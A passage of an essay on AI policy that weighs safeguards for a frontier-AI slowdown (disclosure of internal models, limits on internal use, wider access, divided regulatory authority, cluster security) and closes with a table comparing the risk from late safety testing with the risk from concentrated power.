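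Amodei would keep American export controls on chips during any talks. The controls reduce the danger that China overtakes companies that slow down, but they also give China less reason to accept a deal that keeps it behind. The United States might have to loosen them somewhat in return for inspections, which would make the American lead smaller but easier to measure.

### Safeguards that can accompany a slowdown

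Many of the ways a slowdown could concentrate power depend on secrecy, so disclosure is an obvious safeguard. OpenAI and Anthropic have already revealed several unreleased systems by publishing loss curves. Anthropic's chart includes internal models from August, September and November 2026, and 机器之心 notes that the November one scores far above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model. Outsiders now know roughly how large this gap is, but not which dangerous tasks the November model can perform or what Anthropic uses it for.

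Voluntary disclosure can also arrive late. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, observes that the company's August report described the situation a month earlier, a delay that would have seemed fine a year before but now seems long. In a test of whether a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, the unreleased Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent, against 50.3 for Mythos 5. Outsiders couldn't use the company's best research model, although Mowshowitz can think of several good reasons not to release it. A rule could require companies to publish the date of first internal use and a few test scores within days. This information would do little to help a rival copy the model, though a high score might make the rival hurry.

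Limits on internal use would reduce what a company gains from a model it holds back. Anthropic's wait, as worded, covers only research that improves future models, so the company could still use a new system for business strategy or lobbying. A broader rule could forbid such uses until outside customers had the model too, and require two people from different departments to approve exceptions. Evaluators would need access to the logs to check that the company followed the rule.

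Wider access reduces concentrated power without speeding up the frontier. If, in the racing example, vetted hospitals, universities and defenders of computer networks got a model two months after it was finished, they would be four months of ordinary progress behind the leader. The public, waiting six months, would be 12 months behind. Providing access through its own servers lets the company withdraw the model if something goes wrong, but also lets it choose who benefits. An outside body should therefore at least be able to hear appeals from those the company turns away. Publishing the weights would remove the company's control over access, but nobody could then withdraw the model if releasing it proved to be a mistake.

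Dividing authority would make a regulator harder to abuse. One body could set the limits, another could inspect, and courts could review any order to stop training. Emergency powers could end automatically unless the legislature renewed them. Amodei wants federal law to be a minimum that states could add stricter rules to, so that the federal government would not be the only one deciding. These checks slow decisions, and a regulator that needs three approvals might be too late to stop a dangerous training run. The law could preserve most of the speed by letting an inspector order a short halt alone and requiring a court to approve anything longer.

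Security is harder to reconcile with openness. Anthropic has moved its most sensitive models onto restricted computing clusters, which makes it harder for a careless rival or a foreign government to steal them and benefit from the slowdown. But fewer employees may then be able to see what the company does with the models, and employees are among the people most likely to report an abuse. Giving embedded evaluators access to the clusters would restore some of that oversight.

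Each design's effect on the two risks depends on the conditions below. "Higher" and "lower" compare the risk under each condition with the risk under its alternative, all else being equal.

| Condition | Risk from late safety testing | Risk from concentrated power |
|---|---|---|
| The limit binds all frontier developers | Lower, because nobody has to skip tests to keep up | Lower from a runaway leader or a careless rival; higher from the enforcer, or if newcomers can't enter |
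| The limit binds only some | Higher if an unbound developer overtakes them and tests less | Higher if that developer keeps extending its lead |
| The rule covers internal use | Lower, because testing starts before the model does research | Lower, because holding a model back gains the company less |
| The rule covers only release | Higher, because staff use models that nobody outside has tested | Higher, and it grows with the delay and the speed of research |
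| Independent inspectors find violations quickly | Lower | Lower if no single authority controls the inspectors |
| Companies or governments check themselves | Higher, because bad results can stay secret | Higher, because a cheat can build a hidden lead |
| The careful leader is far ahead | Lower, if it uses the lead to wait | Higher, if it keeps its best models to itself |
| The careful leader is barely ahead | Higher, because a short wait can cost it the lead | Lower while rivals stay level; higher if a careless one breaks away |
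| AI greatly speeds up AI research | Higher, because more changes during each test | Higher, because a short head start can become a large gap |
| Developers spend the time on tests and safeguards | Lower | Lower if the work includes checks on their own power |
| Developers spend the time saving up better methods | Higher when the limit ends | Higher if the leader has saved up more than its rivals |
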